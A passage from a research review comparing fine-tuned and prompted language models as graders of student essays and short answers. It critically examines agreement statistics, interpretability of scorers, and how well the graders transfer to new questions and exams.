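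Habibullah and colleagues' results with commercial models are probably the best support for this approach. The prompts included a reference solution, grading guidelines and a breakdown of the marks for each part, and removing any of these brought no reliable improvement. For the models that stopped giving marks, they suggest fine-tuning and never forbidding partial credit, the second of which takes no extra work.

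### Criteria that people can inspect and control

A test provider might discover that its scorer penalises small grammatical mistakes too heavily. The provider can reduce the weight of the grammar score without changing anything else if the scorer calculates grammar separately, but there may be nothing to adjust if a single model gives the whole essay one score.

Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026), in *Inside the Scorer*, argue that high agreement with human graders can't show whether a model has separate controls of this kind. They looked for such controls inside 25 language models that hadn't been fine-tuned for scoring or for following instructions. They found that changing a model's internal activity in a direction associated with one criterion, such as grammar, had much the same effect on scores as changing it in the direction for another, such as vocabulary. They conclude that providers shouldn't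 treat a model's labels for separate criteria as meaningful until they have checked that the criteria work separately.

Kim and colleagues set out four principles for a scorer that people can inspect:

- **Faithful:** the explanation of a score describes the calculation that actually produced it.
- **Grounded:** the calculation starts from things a person can identify in the answer, such as a reference to the experiment in the doghouse question.
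- **Traceable:** each step of the calculation has a defined purpose and clear inputs.
- **Interchangeable:** a person can carry out any step and replace the machine's result.

Suppose a machine overlooks a doghouse answer's reference to the experiment. Under these principles, a person could correct that one entry and recalculate the score. That would help a student appeal against a score and help a developer find which part of the scorer went wrong. A scorer that agrees with human graders doesn't necessarily allow such corrections. Kim and colleagues point to a 2023 contest in scoring NAEP mathematics answers, where several submissions came close to human accuracy but none met the organisers' criteria for interpretability.

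The makers of the Duolingo English Test, an online proficiency test, build their scores from separate parts. According to Duolingo's *DET technical manual* (2025), the writing scorer measures content, coherence, vocabulary and grammar through features such as the proportion of advanced words. Huang and colleagues quote a 2026 report on the test by Madnani, Mulcaire and Cai, who write that scoring directly with deep learning "cedes both control and verifiability".

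The Duolingo manual also reports that machine and human scores for writing correlate at 0.85, close to the 0.87 correlation between two people's scores. Duolingo takes this similarity as a sign that the machine gives the same weight to the same aspects of writing as people do, but Huang and colleagues' reasoning would rule out that inference.

This doesn't follow if those aspects tend to rise and fall together. Suppose that a human score is the average of four criteria with the same spread, and that every pair of criteria has correlation $\rho$. A machine that measured grammar perfectly and ignored the other three would have a correlation with the human score of

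$$r = \sqrt{\frac{1 + 3\rho}{4}}.$$

If $\rho$ is 0.8, $r$ is 0.92, even though the machine score leaves out three-quarters of what makes up the human score. How Duolingo builds its scores is better evidence of what they measure than the correlation is.

### The argument for training in four premises

If the aim is only to predict the scores people would give to similar answers to the same question, training needs little justification. The scored answers just have to contain some pattern that predicts the scores. A stronger claim is that training makes a model apply the criteria as human graders do. That claim depends on four premises:

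1. Prompted models score differently from people because they lack information about how people apply the criteria.
2. Scored answers contain that information.
3. Training extracts the criteria, not just features that tend to accompany high scores.
4. Human scores are the right standard.

**Missing information.** People who favour better rubrics mostly reject this premise. They blame the instructions, and they expect a model to apply the criteria well once they are properly stated. Their view would gain support if a rewritten rubric, with no scored answers, made a prompted model agree with human graders as closely as the graders agree with each other. The premise would also fail if a simple correction for bias, like the one Kucia and colleagues recommend, closed the gap.

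If the gap between a model and human graders remained after careful rewriting of the rubric, then closed when developers fine-tuned the same model, that would count against relying on better rubrics. Comparing a small trained model with a large prompted one can't settle this, because the models differ in more than their training. The evidence so far differs by task. Good prompts were enough for some commercial models on the computer-vision exam, but they didn't keep OpRaise's models from bunching essay marks in the middle, possibly because a programming question can come with a reference solution, while an essay question has no single answer to compare with.

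Those who want each criterion scored separately have reason to doubt that a total score contains enough information. The carbon monoxide item has ten yes/no categories, so an answer can get a total of 5 in 252 ways. A model trained only on totals would have to infer from many answers which statements had earned the points. Gurin Schleifer and colleagues avoided this by training a classifier for each category, and the balloon question also has a separate human label for each of its five criteria. Most essay collections have much less detailed scores.

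A study could test this premise by training one model on total scores and another on separate labels for each criterion. If both predicted new totals equally well, but only the model trained on separate labels could identify which criteria an answer met, then totals would be enough for learning to predict scores but not for learning the criteria. If the model trained on totals identified the criteria just as well, the objection would be much weaker.

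**Criteria or correlates.** Huang and colleagues deny that agreement can establish this premise, and Kim and colleagues want a design that doesn't assume it. The most useful evidence would come from answers that meet a criterion but lack the features that usually accompany it, or the reverse. For example, if a trained grader gave credit for stating that heated water loses kinetic energy, it would have learned the vocabulary of good answers rather than the physics.

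If trained graders consistently refused credit for such answers, and changed their scores only when the relevant content changed, the argument that accurate scoring requires separate controls would be much weaker. Students might still need those controls to challenge a score. Huang and colleagues' experiment can't show whether trained graders would behave this way, because it left out fine-tuned models to get a clean baseline.

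Even if a trained grader showed the same lack of separate controls, there would be two possible explanations. The model might have merged criteria that human graders keep apart, or it might have copied a common human tendency to let an overall impression of an essay influence the score for each criterion, which researchers call the halo effect. Huang and colleagues couldn't tell these explanations apart because their essays had only overall human scores.

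Nobody in this debate rejects human scores completely, but even supporters of training qualify their use as the standard. Habibullah and colleagues found that some trained models disagreed with human graders less than the graders disagreed with each other. They call these models more reliable, but not more correct. Hardy asks for labels that people have verified against the rubric, which is a stricter standard than the recorded score.

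Someone who puts the rubric first treats a human score as fallible evidence of how well an answer meets it. If graders reward length and the rubric doesn't, a model trained on their scores could agree with them more but follow the rubric less. To check whether the human scores are wrong, an expert panel could rescore answers on which the graders and a prompted model disagree, without knowing which scores came from people. If the panel mostly agreed with the model, the human scores would be a poor target for training. If it agreed with the graders, they probably knew something that the rubric had left out.

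### Where the approaches fit together

Developers can train a model and still give it a rubric. The models that Habibullah and colleagues trained received the rubric and reference solution with each answer. *Rubric Spans are Label Representations* (2026) combines training and rubrics more closely by training scorers to read the rubric's text together with the answer, then testing them on questions that weren't in the training data. This addresses a practical problem that the four premises leave out, which is that a grader could learn the criteria for one exam perfectly and be useless on the next. Hardy favours training but notes that fine-tuned models transfer poorly between questions.

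Developers can also use training inside a scorer that people can inspect. For example, one of Duolingo's features for coherence is a 0-to-6 rating from a language model fine-tuned on expert ratings. Kim and colleagues have a language model identify which statements an answer contains, then use human scores to learn how much each statement should count. They also fine-tuned a smaller model to identify the statements more cheaply, using labels from a larger model instead of human scores. Hardy, one of Kim's co-authors, himself recommends both training objectives for each item and scorers whose workings people can interpret.

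## Does training raise agreement with human scores?

In 2023, Latif and Zhai made a much-cited early case for training. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, and Google's BERT on six science tasks, including the question about gas-filled balloons. Each task had between 1,144 and 1,428 scored answers for training. On new answers, GPT-3.5 matched the human scores about 91 percent of the time and BERT about 84 percent, so GPT-3.5 made about half as many errors. The gap is 7.6 percentage points, which Latif and Zhai report as a 9.1 percent increase because they measure it relative to BERT's accuracy.

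The gap differed between tasks. Both models got 97 percent of the labels right on the balloon question, while GPT-3.5 was 7 to 10 points ahead on each of the four tasks where an answer gets a single overall level. Because the experiment compares two trained models, it can't show how much training improved either one. Latif and Zhai planned to compare the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 with the original, but they reported results only for the two trained models.

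In a follow-up in Chinese, *Fine-tuning ChatGPT for Automatic Scoring of Written Scientific Explanations in Chinese*, Yang, Latif and colleagues (2025) collected 7,626 student explanations in Beijing of such things as why a bicycle pump gets warm. The fine-tuned ChatGPT agreed with people on whether a whole explanation was correct in 80 to 94 percent of cases, depending on the item. When it judged the student's reasoning separately, its accuracy ranged from 75 to 96 percent. These are yes/no verdicts, so a program can often agree with people without distinguishing good answers from bad. On the first item, people accepted 145 of the 242 test answers, so a program that accepted everything would have agreed with them 60 percent of the time. Like the earlier study, this one gives no score for the untrained model, so it's impossible to tell how much of the accuracy came from fine-tuning.

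### Small trained models against large prompted ones

Gurin Schleifer and colleagues summarise three studies by other researchers that directly compared trained graders with prompted ones. Chamieh, Zesch and Giebermann (2024) found that fine-tuned models generally did better than prompted ones on mathematics, science and English answers. Kortemeyer (2024) found that fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa models outperformed GPT-4 on science questions. Ferreira Mello and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuned BERT models beat GPT-4o on both undergraduate computer science answers in English and eighth-grade biology answers in Portuguese, even though GPT-4o's prompt included scored examples.

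The advantage of training varied with the type of question. According to *Beyond Scores* (2024), the prompted models in Chamieh's study did well on general-knowledge questions but struggled with those that required specialist knowledge or complicated reasoning.

In *Automated Assessment in Math Education*, Baral, Worden and colleagues made a similar comparison on middle-school mathematics. They took 50 open questions, each with 100 answers that teachers had scored from 0 to 4. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 4,000 answers and tested it on the other 1,000. GPT-4 Turbo scored the same 1,000 using a general rubric and no examples. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance as QWK does but counts every disagreement equally, was 0.422 for the trained model and 0.266 for GPT-4 Turbo. But root mean square error, which gives large errors extra weight, hardly differed,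 at 1.12 points for the trained model and 1.16 for GPT-4 Turbo.

So the trained model matched the teachers' exact score more often than GPT-4 did, but its scores were about as far off overall. A third scoring method in the study helps explain why. It finds the most similar past answer to the same question and copies that answer's score, without using a rubric. Its kappa was 0.362, also well above GPT-4's, although its root mean square error was the worst of the three. Baral and colleagues point out that both methods based on teachers' scores gave 4s often, as the teachers did, while GPT-4 spread its scores differently. Part of the gain in exact agreement therefore probably came from learning how often teachers give each score, rather than from judging the mathematics better.

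Comparisons like these are useful to a school choosing between the two kinds of grader, but they can't isolate the effect of training.

### Hardy's meta-analysis

The same problem affects the largest body of evidence on short answers. Hardy collected 890 results from eight studies that scored answers to the ten ASAP short-answer items. Each result is the QWK between human scores and the scores of one model, set up in one way, on one item. Hardy used regression to estimate how QWK varies with model type, model size, item type and how well two human graders agree on the item. The regression also allowed for differences between studies, models and training methods.

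Decoders such as GPT agreed with human graders less than encoders such as BERT did. Both kinds of model agreed with human graders less on the five reading items than on the five science items. Agreement between human graders on an item didn't predict how well the models would do on it.

Hardy's abstract puts the decoders' disadvantage at 0.37, which is easy to misread as a difference in QWK. The regression doesn't use QWK directly. It uses a stretched version of it, the Fisher transformation:

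$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+\text{QWK}}{1-\text{QWK}}.$$

A rise in QWK from 0.90 to 0.95 is a bigger step in $z$ than one from 0.50 to 0.55, and the statistics behave better on the $z$ scale. The estimate for decoders is −0.39 in $z$. The 0.37 comes from converting 0.39 back as if it were itself a QWK, so it describes a fall from 0.37 to 0. Most of the results are much higher than 0.37, so the same estimate means a smaller fall for them. For example, an encoder with a QWK of 0.75 would have a $z$ of 0.97. Subtracting 0.39 leaves 0.58, which converts to a QWK of 0.52. For reading items the estimate is −0.21, which would lower a QWK of 0.75 to 0.64.

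Both would be large differences in practice, but the decoder difference is very uncertain. Its 95 percent interval would put the decoder in this example anywhere from 0.30 to 0.68. An analysis with the same structure but a different statistical method gave a much smaller disadvantage, with an interval that included zero. Hardy warns readers to trust the direction of the estimates but not their size.

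Even the direction of the difference between encoders and decoders could have another explanation, because the two groups also differed in whether researchers had trained them. By Hardy's counts, all 320 results for BERT and similar models came from fine-tuned models, while 490 of the 570 results for decoders came from models that researchers had only prompted. The two studies that only prompted decoders had median QWKs of 0.45 and 0.63, while the four that only fine-tuned BERT-like models had medians between 0.69 and 0.76. One would expect this pattern if training mattered a great deal and architecture didn't matter at all.

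Hardy's regression includes the training method, but that can't fully solve the problem. As far as the counts show, none of its four categories of training method contains both encoders and decoders, so the data offer no direct comparison of the two after the same training. The regression can separate the effect of architecture from that of training method only by assuming that differences between training methods follow a certain distribution.

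One of Hardy's robustness checks fits this reading. One study, which only prompted its models, had supplied 360 of the 890 results. Hardy removed it and a smaller study, then ran nine versions of the analysis on the remaining 490 results. Decoders did worse in all nine, but the difference was statistically significant in only one. The disadvantage on reading items was significant in every version.

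Hardy argues that models have trouble with reading items because these depend more on meaning and less on matching facts. In one item, students read a story and name a character trait of a girl called Rose, with a detail to support it. Some wrote that she was "frustrated" or "helping", which are a feeling and an action rather than traits. Human graders had little trouble with this, and their QWK with each other was 0.968, compared with 0.734 for the best model and 0.495 for GPT-4. Hardy tried giving models the whole story, more detailed instructions about traits and room to reason, and saw little improvement. In this informal trial with older models, rewriting the instructions didn't make up for the lack of training. Training didn't bring models up to the human level on this item either.

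The Rose item also illustrates the third finding, since it was the easiest for people and the hardest for models. A programme therefore can't assume that a machine will do well on an item because its human graders agree. But these results don't establish that human agreement and machine performance are unrelated, because there are only ten items and Hardy's interval for the relationship runs from clearly negative to clearly positive. Higgins and colleagues also suspected that the second human graders didn't always work independently, in which case human-human agreement would be a poor measure of how hard these items are.

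The analysis also found some smaller effects. Larger models agreed slightly more with human scores, and agreement rose with vocabulary size (the number of distinct tokens a model recognises) up to a point. Hardy suggests this is because very small vocabularies break children's misspellings into fragments, and very large ones include tokens that the model rarely saw in training.

Hardy found 75 studies that had used pretrained models on this collection, and rejected 65 of them because they didn't report QWK or didn't cover all ten items. Hardy suspects that researchers tend to leave out the items on which their models do badly. If so, published figures that cover only a few items are probably too optimistic, for both trained and prompted graders.

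### The same model with and without training

A cleaner test compares one model's scores on the same answers with and without fine-tuning. *Learning from Scoring Disagreements* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports this comparison for five sizes of Qwen, an open-weight decoder from Alibaba. It uses two standard collections of short answers, SciEntsBank (school science) and Beetle (basic electricity). The models without fine-tuning were given three scored examples in the prompt. The table gives QWK with the human labels on new answers to questions that were in the training data.

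| Qwen model | SciEntsBank, prompted | SciEntsBank, trained | Beetle, prompted | Beetle, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 0.02 | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.77 |
| 0.6 billion | 0.03 | 0.71 | 0.13 | 0.76 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.36 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| 4 billion | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| 8 billion | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.74 |

Training raised agreement for every model on both collections and nearly eliminated the differences between model sizes. With a prompt alone, the smallest model agreed very poorly with human scores, but after training it was within 0.06 of the best model on SciEntsBank and was the best on Beetle. All five models are decoders, so a change of architecture can't explain their gains.

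Some of these gains have little to do with judging answers. Chen and colleagues note that prompted models often produce vague replies instead of a definite score, and a model with half a billion parameters may not follow the instructions at all. Models also have to learn how the labels in these two collections are used. Human graders sorted answers into categories such as "contradictory" and "irrelevant", and a model may correctly treat an answer as wrong but choose a different label from the graders. QWK treats the categories as steps on a scale, so choosing the wrong label for a wrong answer can greatly reduce the measured agreement.

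The results for the larger models are better evidence, because these models were already fairly good before training and their QWK still rose by 0.2 to 0.33. However, the prompted 4-billion model has exactly the same three results on two different sets of Beetle answers, which looks like a copying mistake.

Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned two encoders, which came last. BERT reached a QWK of 0.20 on SciEntsBank and 0.63 on Beetle, and the newer DeBERTa reached 0.29 and 0.69. The SciEntsBank figures are low enough to suggest that the training didn't work properly. Still, trained decoders outperformed trained encoders both here and in Latif and Zhai's study, which counts against the idea that encoders are better graders in general.

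Chen and colleagues then ran a second round of training on the hard answers. To find them, they scored every training answer with both the trained and the prompted model. An answer counted as hard if the gap between the two models' scores, or between the trained model's score and the human one, was more than a set number of standard deviations above the average gap. The second round, which used LoRA, raised the 4-billion-parameter model's QWK from 0.75 to 0.77 on SciEntsBank and from 0.76 to 0.79 on Beetle. Almost all of the improvement over prompting had come from the first round.

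Results for essays are similar. *When Rubrics Change* (2026) compares the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 before and after fine-tuning on essays that test critical thinking. The share of essays that got exactly the human score rose only from 37.2 to 39.9 percent. The F1 score, which here measures how well the model assigns each score level, rose much more, from 0.222 to 0.353. The paper attributes this to the trained model using the full range of scores, instead of bunching its scores in the middle as prompted models often do.

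*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) describes an experiment on essays from TOEFL, a test for learners of English. Wang and Gayed fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on only 480 essays and got a QWK of 0.78, which was far higher than GPT-3.5's score with instructions alone and also higher than that of the more capable GPT-4.

### Models from 2026

GPT-4 dates from 2023, and schools can now use much stronger models. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, Rangel and Davalos (2026) prompted 22 of them, most released in 2026, to score essays from ASAP 2.0, the collection of American school essays that Kucia and colleagues also used. The models were given the official rubric but no examples. On 1,000 essays, the 18 open-weight models had a median QWK of 0.481, and the best, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, reached 0.604. Rangel and Davalos compare these results with two published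 figures for the same collection, human-human agreement of 0.745 and the 0.78 to 0.80 that Ormerod and Kehat reached with fine-tuned models in 2025.

Using a better open-weight model did not remove the need for scored essays. Larger models weren't reliably better, and some newer versions did worse than the ones they replaced. GLM-5.3, for example, scored 0.50, a tenth of a point below GLM-5.2.

The best commercial models may have caught up with fine-tuned models. Without training on scored essays, Claude Fable 5.1 reached a QWK of 0.748 with human graders and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 0.734, both about as high as human-human agreement. But Rangel and Davalos tested these models on only 50 essays, and the 95 percent interval for Fable runs from 0.588 to 0.853. That range includes the results of fine-tuned models and the 0.610 that an open-weight model, MiniMax-M2.7, got on the same 50 essays.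 MiniMax-M2.7 got only 0.50 on all 1,000 essays, so the 50 may also have been easier to score than average. Running the two Claude models on all 1,000 would do more to settle the question than any comparison with GPT-4.

Rangel and Davalos also tested whether a few scored essays could close the gap without fine-tuning. They averaged the scores of the three best open-weight models, combined this average with the length of the essay, and used 100 human-scored essays to work out how to turn the result into a score from 1 to 6. In one run the formula was

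$$s = -6.91 + 0.57\,\bar{m} + 1.39\,\ell,$$

where $\bar{m}$ is the average of the three models' scores and $\ell$ is the natural logarithm of the number of words. An essay started with a score of 1 and gained a point for each of five cut-points that $s$ exceeded: 1.83, 2.52, 3.43, 4.08 and 5.03. The QWK on the remaining essays averaged 0.758 over 40 runs, slightly above human-human agreement and not far below the fine-tuned models. Even 25 scored essays were enough for 0.716.

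They conclude that calibration, not model capacity, limits prompted scoring. The models can tell better essays from worse ones but don't place the cut-points between scores where people do. Their results support only part of this. When they adjusted the cut-points without using length, the three-model average reached 0.621, while length alone, with no language model, reached 0.688. Most of the improvement therefore came from adding length rather than from moving the cut-points.

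When all three language models score an essay 3, the formula gives it a 2 if it has 200 words, a 3 if it has 400 and a 4 if it has 610. Rangel and Davalos advise against using length to score essays when the results matter. They suggest reporting how well length alone performs so that readers can see how much a grader improves on it.

On ASAP 2.0, fine-tuning lets a model learn how human scores rise with essay length, and a formula with a few adjustable numbers achieves most of the fine-tuned models' QWK by learning the same relationship. This doesn't show that fine-tuned models rely on length, but it means their lead of about 0.2 over the best open-weight prompted model isn't by itself evidence that they read essays better.

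### Partly correct answers

This problem is less likely when short science answers are scored on separate criteria, because a grader has to get each criterion right. Prompted models generally did worse than trained ones on the German benchmark built by Sun and colleagues, especially on the detailed labels for single concepts and skills.

Gurin Schleifer and colleagues provide the most detailed comparison of this kind. Besides the item on smoking and exercise, they used one about why a man with anaemia finds exercise difficult, scored on the same ten yes/no criteria. For the test, the expert who had designed the rubric scored answers from 152 students who weren't among the 669 in the training data. A second biology expert, the trained BERT-type model and three prompted models then scored the same answers.

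The researchers counted the criteria on which each grader differed from the first expert. This is stricter than comparing totals, because a grader who wrongly gives one point and wrongly withholds another gets the right total but makes two errors. The table gives the average number of errors per answer, out of a possible ten. The overall figure gives equal weight to each total from 0 to 10. The figure for partly correct answers is the average over those that met four to seven criteria.

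| Grader | Item | Overall | No criteria met | Four to seven met | All ten met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second expert | Smoking | 0.20 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Trained model | Smoking | 0.79 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.2 | Smoking | 1.66 | 1.10 | 2.59 | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Smoking | 0.91 | 0.80 | 1.37 | 0.09 |
| Second expert | Anaemia | 0.29 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Trained model | Anaemia | 0.88 | 0.17 | 1.26 | 1.18 |
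| GPT-5.2 | Anaemia | 1.42 | 0.71 | 2.51 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anaemia | 3.86 | 5.57 | 3.95 | 2.18 |

The trained model made about half as many errors as GPT-5.2 on the smoking item and about 60 percent as many on the anaemia item. Most of the difference came from partly correct answers, where GPT-5.2 misjudged about one in four criteria and the trained model about one in eight. The second expert misjudged fewer than one in thirty, so training closed a little over half of the gap between GPT-5.2 and a human expert on these answers.

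On complete answers, however, GPT-5.2 did better than the trained model. It made no errors on the anaemia answers that met every criterion, while the trained model wrongly rejected more than one criterion per answer. This may be because GPT-5.2 was generous. A grader that credits criteria too readily will do well on answers that meet all of them and worse on answers that meet none. GPT-5.2's results on these two kinds of answer fit that pattern.

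Generosity alone can't explain the errors in the middle, though. Suppose a grader wrongly accepts a fixed share $a$ of the criteria an answer fails to meet, and wrongly rejects a fixed share $b$ of those it meets. For an answer that meets $k$ of the ten criteria, the expected number of errors is

$$(10-k)\,a + k\,b.$$

For GPT-5.2 on the smoking item, a straight line from the error rate on empty answers (1.10) to the rate on complete ones (0.09) predicts about 0.6 errors on an answer that meets five criteria, but the actual figure was 2.7. The criteria must therefore be harder to judge in a partly correct answer, where a student may hint at a step without stating it or get half of a causal link right. The trained model also made more errors on partly correct answers than a straight line predicts, though the gap was smaller, and the second expert showed no such gap.

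Yang and colleagues similarly found that, even after fine-tuning, ChatGPT had more trouble identifying wrong answers when their reasoning was sophisticated. On the item about making water boil with ice, human graders had rejected 97 of the test explanations. The fine-tuned model also rejected all 24 of those with simple reasoning, but only 21 of the 32 with the most sophisticated reasoning.

With only ten examples per criterion, Claude came close to the trained model on the smoking item. On the anaemia item it was by far the worst grader, and it got more than half of the verdicts wrong on answers that met no criteria. Gurin Schleifer and colleagues call this erratic and don't explain it. Since the two items are so alike, the most likely cause is something in the prompts for the anaemia item or in how Claude's replies were handled. An earlier study had developed those prompts for GPT-4o, and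 Gurin Schleifer's team acknowledges that prompts tailored to each model might have given different results. The smoking item shows that a prompted model can come close to a trained one on partly correct answers, which one would not expect from the GPT models' averages.

More examples in the prompt helped GPT-4o, but most of the improvement came by the sixth example per criterion. It made about three errors on partly correct answers with two examples per criterion and about two and a half with ten. GPT-5.2 did no better than GPT-4o with the same ten examples. Other studies disagree about the value of examples. Hardy reports that no GPT model improved with more of them in Chamieh's experiments. But in the exam study by Habibullah and colleagues, two worked examples per question cut one open-weight model's average error by a quarter.

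Gurin Schleifer and colleagues take the overall pattern as evidence that agreement on partly correct answers improves with more data from the task. Only the number of examples differed among the versions of GPT-4o, so that part of the argument is sound. The comparison between ten examples and 669 is less clear because the type of model also changed. The trained grader was an encoder built for Hebrew, the language of the answers, while the prompted graders were general-purpose decoders. The trained grader also learned from scores given mostly by the same expert whose scores it was tested against, so it could have picked up that expert's habits as well as the rubric. Fine-tuning a decoder on the same 669 students' answers and testing it against a different expert's scores would separate these influences.

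## Do the gains hold on other exams and under reworded instructions?

A model can learn to score answers to one question well without learning anything that helps with the next. *SemEval-2013 Task 7* (Dzikovska, Nielsen and colleagues, 2013) gives two school science questions that show why. One asks how students separated salt from water, and the reference answer is that the water evaporated and left the salt. The other asks how to find out which of two minerals is harder, and its reference answer is that the harder one will scratch the other. A model trained on the salt question could score new answers to it accurately by looking for phrases like "evaporated" and "dried up", but these wouldn't help it score answers about the minerals. It could also learn how often graders gave full marks for the salt question, which may be different for the next one.

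Most of the gains described so far were measured on new answers to questions the models had trained on. Hardy remarks that fine-tuned models transfer poorly between questions, so these gains may not hold on a new exam.

### New answers, new questions and new subjects

Dzikovska and colleagues ran a contest in 2013 on the Beetle and SciEntsBank collections of short answers. Nine teams took part, and eight of them built systems to sort answers into five categories, such as "correct" and "contradictory". The organisers tested the systems on three kinds of material:

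- unseen answers, which are new answers to questions in the training data
- unseen questions, which are left out of the training data but cover the same subjects
- unseen domains, which are questions from three of SciEntsBank's fifteen science modules, all left out of the training data

The table shows results for three of the systems on SciEntsBank. The measure is the average F1 score across categories, with more common categories given more weight.

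| System | Unseen answers | Unseen questions | Unseen domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETS, second entry | 0.625 | 0.356 | 0.434 |
| CoMeT | 0.598 | 0.299 | 0.252 |
| SoftCardinality | 0.537 | 0.492 | 0.471 |
| Simple word overlap | 0.435 | 0.402 | 0.396 |
| Always the commonest category | 0.260 | 0.239 | 0.249 |

Results on familiar questions were a poor guide to which system would do best on new ones. The two systems that did best on familiar questions did worse than simple word overlap on new questions. In new domains, CoMeT was hardly better than a program that gives every answer the same label. SoftCardinality was well behind the top two on familiar questions, but its results dropped little on new questions, and it did best on both new questions and new domains.

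On SciEntsBank, the size of the drop also depended on how detailed the labels were. The best result fell by 0.03 from familiar to new questions when systems only had to decide whether an answer was right or wrong, and by 0.13 when they had to choose among the five categories. Judging whether an answer is right may carry over to new questions better than judging what is wrong with it, but the Beetle results don't fit this explanation, since the drop there was about 0.1 for both tasks.

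These systems are much older than today's language models, but the drop still occurs with the newer models. Sun and colleagues kept 22 of their 112 German questions out of training. They scored each answer for overall correctness and, in science subjects, for its use of particular concepts and for skills such as reasoning. The table gives the average F1 across score levels, out of 100, for the trained model that did best on the new questions and for the best prompted model.

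| What the label measures | Trained, familiar questions | Trained, new questions | Prompted, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall correctness | 76.7 | 69.5 | 66.1 |
| Use of concepts | 72.4 | 60.0 | 59.9 |
| Skills | 70.0 | 65.4 | 60.3 |

The trained models have 3 billion parameters, and the prompted ones are OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and, for skills, GPT-4o-mini. On new questions, the trained models led by three to five points for correctness and skills and had almost no lead for concepts. There were only 22 new questions, two of them in physics, so a different selection could easily change these gaps.

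Sun and colleagues conclude that a trained grader can handle new questions because its input includes the rubric. Without the rubric, a model has to store each question's criteria in its weights, and those criteria may not apply to the next question. The results for skills support this explanation. Six models with a classification head first learned from answers and sample solutions alone, then from the same material plus the question and rubric. On average, the extra text improved F1 by one point on familiar questions and six points on new ones. It made no such difference for overall correctness, probably because comparing an answer with the sample solution was enough.

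A 2026 contest used an earlier release of the same German collection. According to Gombert, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Report on the BEA 2026 Shared Task on Rubric-based Short Answer Scoring*, the winners fine-tuned Qwen models with LoRA, turned the rubrics into checklists and decision trees, added background knowledge and took a vote across several models. IWM (2026), the German research institute behind the winning entry, reports that the entry came first on familiar and new questions. Detmar Meurers, a member of the team, takes this as evidence that reliable scoring requires specialised methods rather than general AI applications. But the entry combined so many methods that it's impossible to tell from its win how much training contributed. Gombert and colleagues still call new questions a central challenge.

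### Training on many tasks at once

A model trained on many kinds of question has less opportunity to rely on the quirks of any one kind. Researchers tested this with four reading exercises, in which students explained a text to themselves, thought aloud, wrote a summary or paraphrased a sentence. Experts had scored the answers on 37 rubrics in total. The researchers fine-tuned one model on all four exercises and compared it with four models, one for each exercise.

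With a 3-billion-parameter Llama, the combined model did better on 29 of the 37 rubrics and worse on four. The largest gain was in paraphrasing, which had only about 1,000 training examples, while each of the other exercises had 6,000 or 7,000. Its average result rose from 0.69 to 0.79, where 1 is perfect, and with a smaller Llama it rose from 0.52 to 0.77. Scored answers to one exercise can therefore make up for a shortage in another. The test answers were about texts that hadn't appeared in training, but the rubrics were the same, so the experiment doesn't show how the combined model would handle a new rubric.

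*AI-Enabled grading with near-domain data for scaling feedback with human-level accuracy* (2025) similarly finds that having scored answers to related questions reduces how many scored answers a new question needs. But a small set of examples may not be enough. Walsh, Mamidanna and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning for Better Few Shot Prompting*, found that fine-tuning on a small amount of data did little for Llama models but could improve OpenAI's. Their tests were limited, but they also saw some signs that the benefit depends on the subject.

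Prompted graders can have a similar problem when the scored examples in the prompt come from another test. *S-GRADES* (Seuti and Ray Choudhury, 2026) brought together 14 collections of essays and short answers and tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Scout on them. One experiment put five scored examples from one collection in the prompt for scoring another, and compared the QWK with the result for examples from the collection being scored.

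Replacing examples from the original ASAP essays with examples from ASAP 2.0 lowered QWK on the original essays by 5 percent for GPT-4o mini and 96 percent for Llama, but raised it by 9 percent for Gemini. Using essays as examples for scoring short answers lowered QWK by 13 percent for GPT-4o mini, 47 percent for Llama and 76 percent for Gemini.

Llama's sharp drop in agreement on essays may have more to do with the scale than with judgement. The original ASAP essays come in eight sets, some scored from 0 to 3 and one from 0 to 60, while ASAP 2.0 has a single short scale. A model that copied the scale of its examples could lose nearly all agreement even if it ranked the essays as well as before. Gemini's improvement is also hard to interpret. Its average QWK on these essays was 0.952 in a separate test with examples from the right collection. A 9 percent rise from there would exceed the maximum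 of 1, so the comparison must have started from a lower figure. Seuti and Ray Choudhury tested no fine-tuned models, so their results show only that putting scored examples from the wrong test in a prompt can lower agreement.

### Two computing exams with two human graders

Habibullah and colleagues ran the most complete test of whether training carries over to another exam. They used two practical exams from King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia. In the computer-vision exam, worth 35 marks, 570 students wrote code for tasks such as dividing an image into labelled regions. The machine-learning exam, from another course, was taken by 1,038 students and worth about 65 marks. Two people independently marked every student's work.

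The researchers fine-tuned five open-weight models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. They set aside a fifth of the students for testing, which left about 3,900 training examples. Each example was one student's answer to one question, and the target was the average of the two human marks. They used LoRA to train three versions of each model, one on each of the two exams and one on both together.

The table shows the mean absolute error, in marks, against the average of the two human graders' marks. For the same test students, the graders differed by an average of 2.83 marks in computer vision and 5.19 in machine learning.

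| Model | Vision exam: untrained | Trained on other exam | Trained on both | Machine-learning exam: untrained | Trained on other exam | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 6.60 | 3.22 | 1.84 | 6.48 | 6.37 | 3.40 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 4.06 | 3.29 | 1.89 | 7.70 | 5.41 | 3.29 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 4.76 | 2.59 | 1.75 | 8.60 | 5.22 | 3.45 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 4.29 | 3.79 | 1.88 | 4.66 | 4.79 | 3.53 |
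| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.99 | 4.95 | 2.01 | 12.30 | 5.02 | 3.37 |
| Mean | 5.54 | 3.57 | 1.87 | 7.95 | 5.36 | 3.41 |

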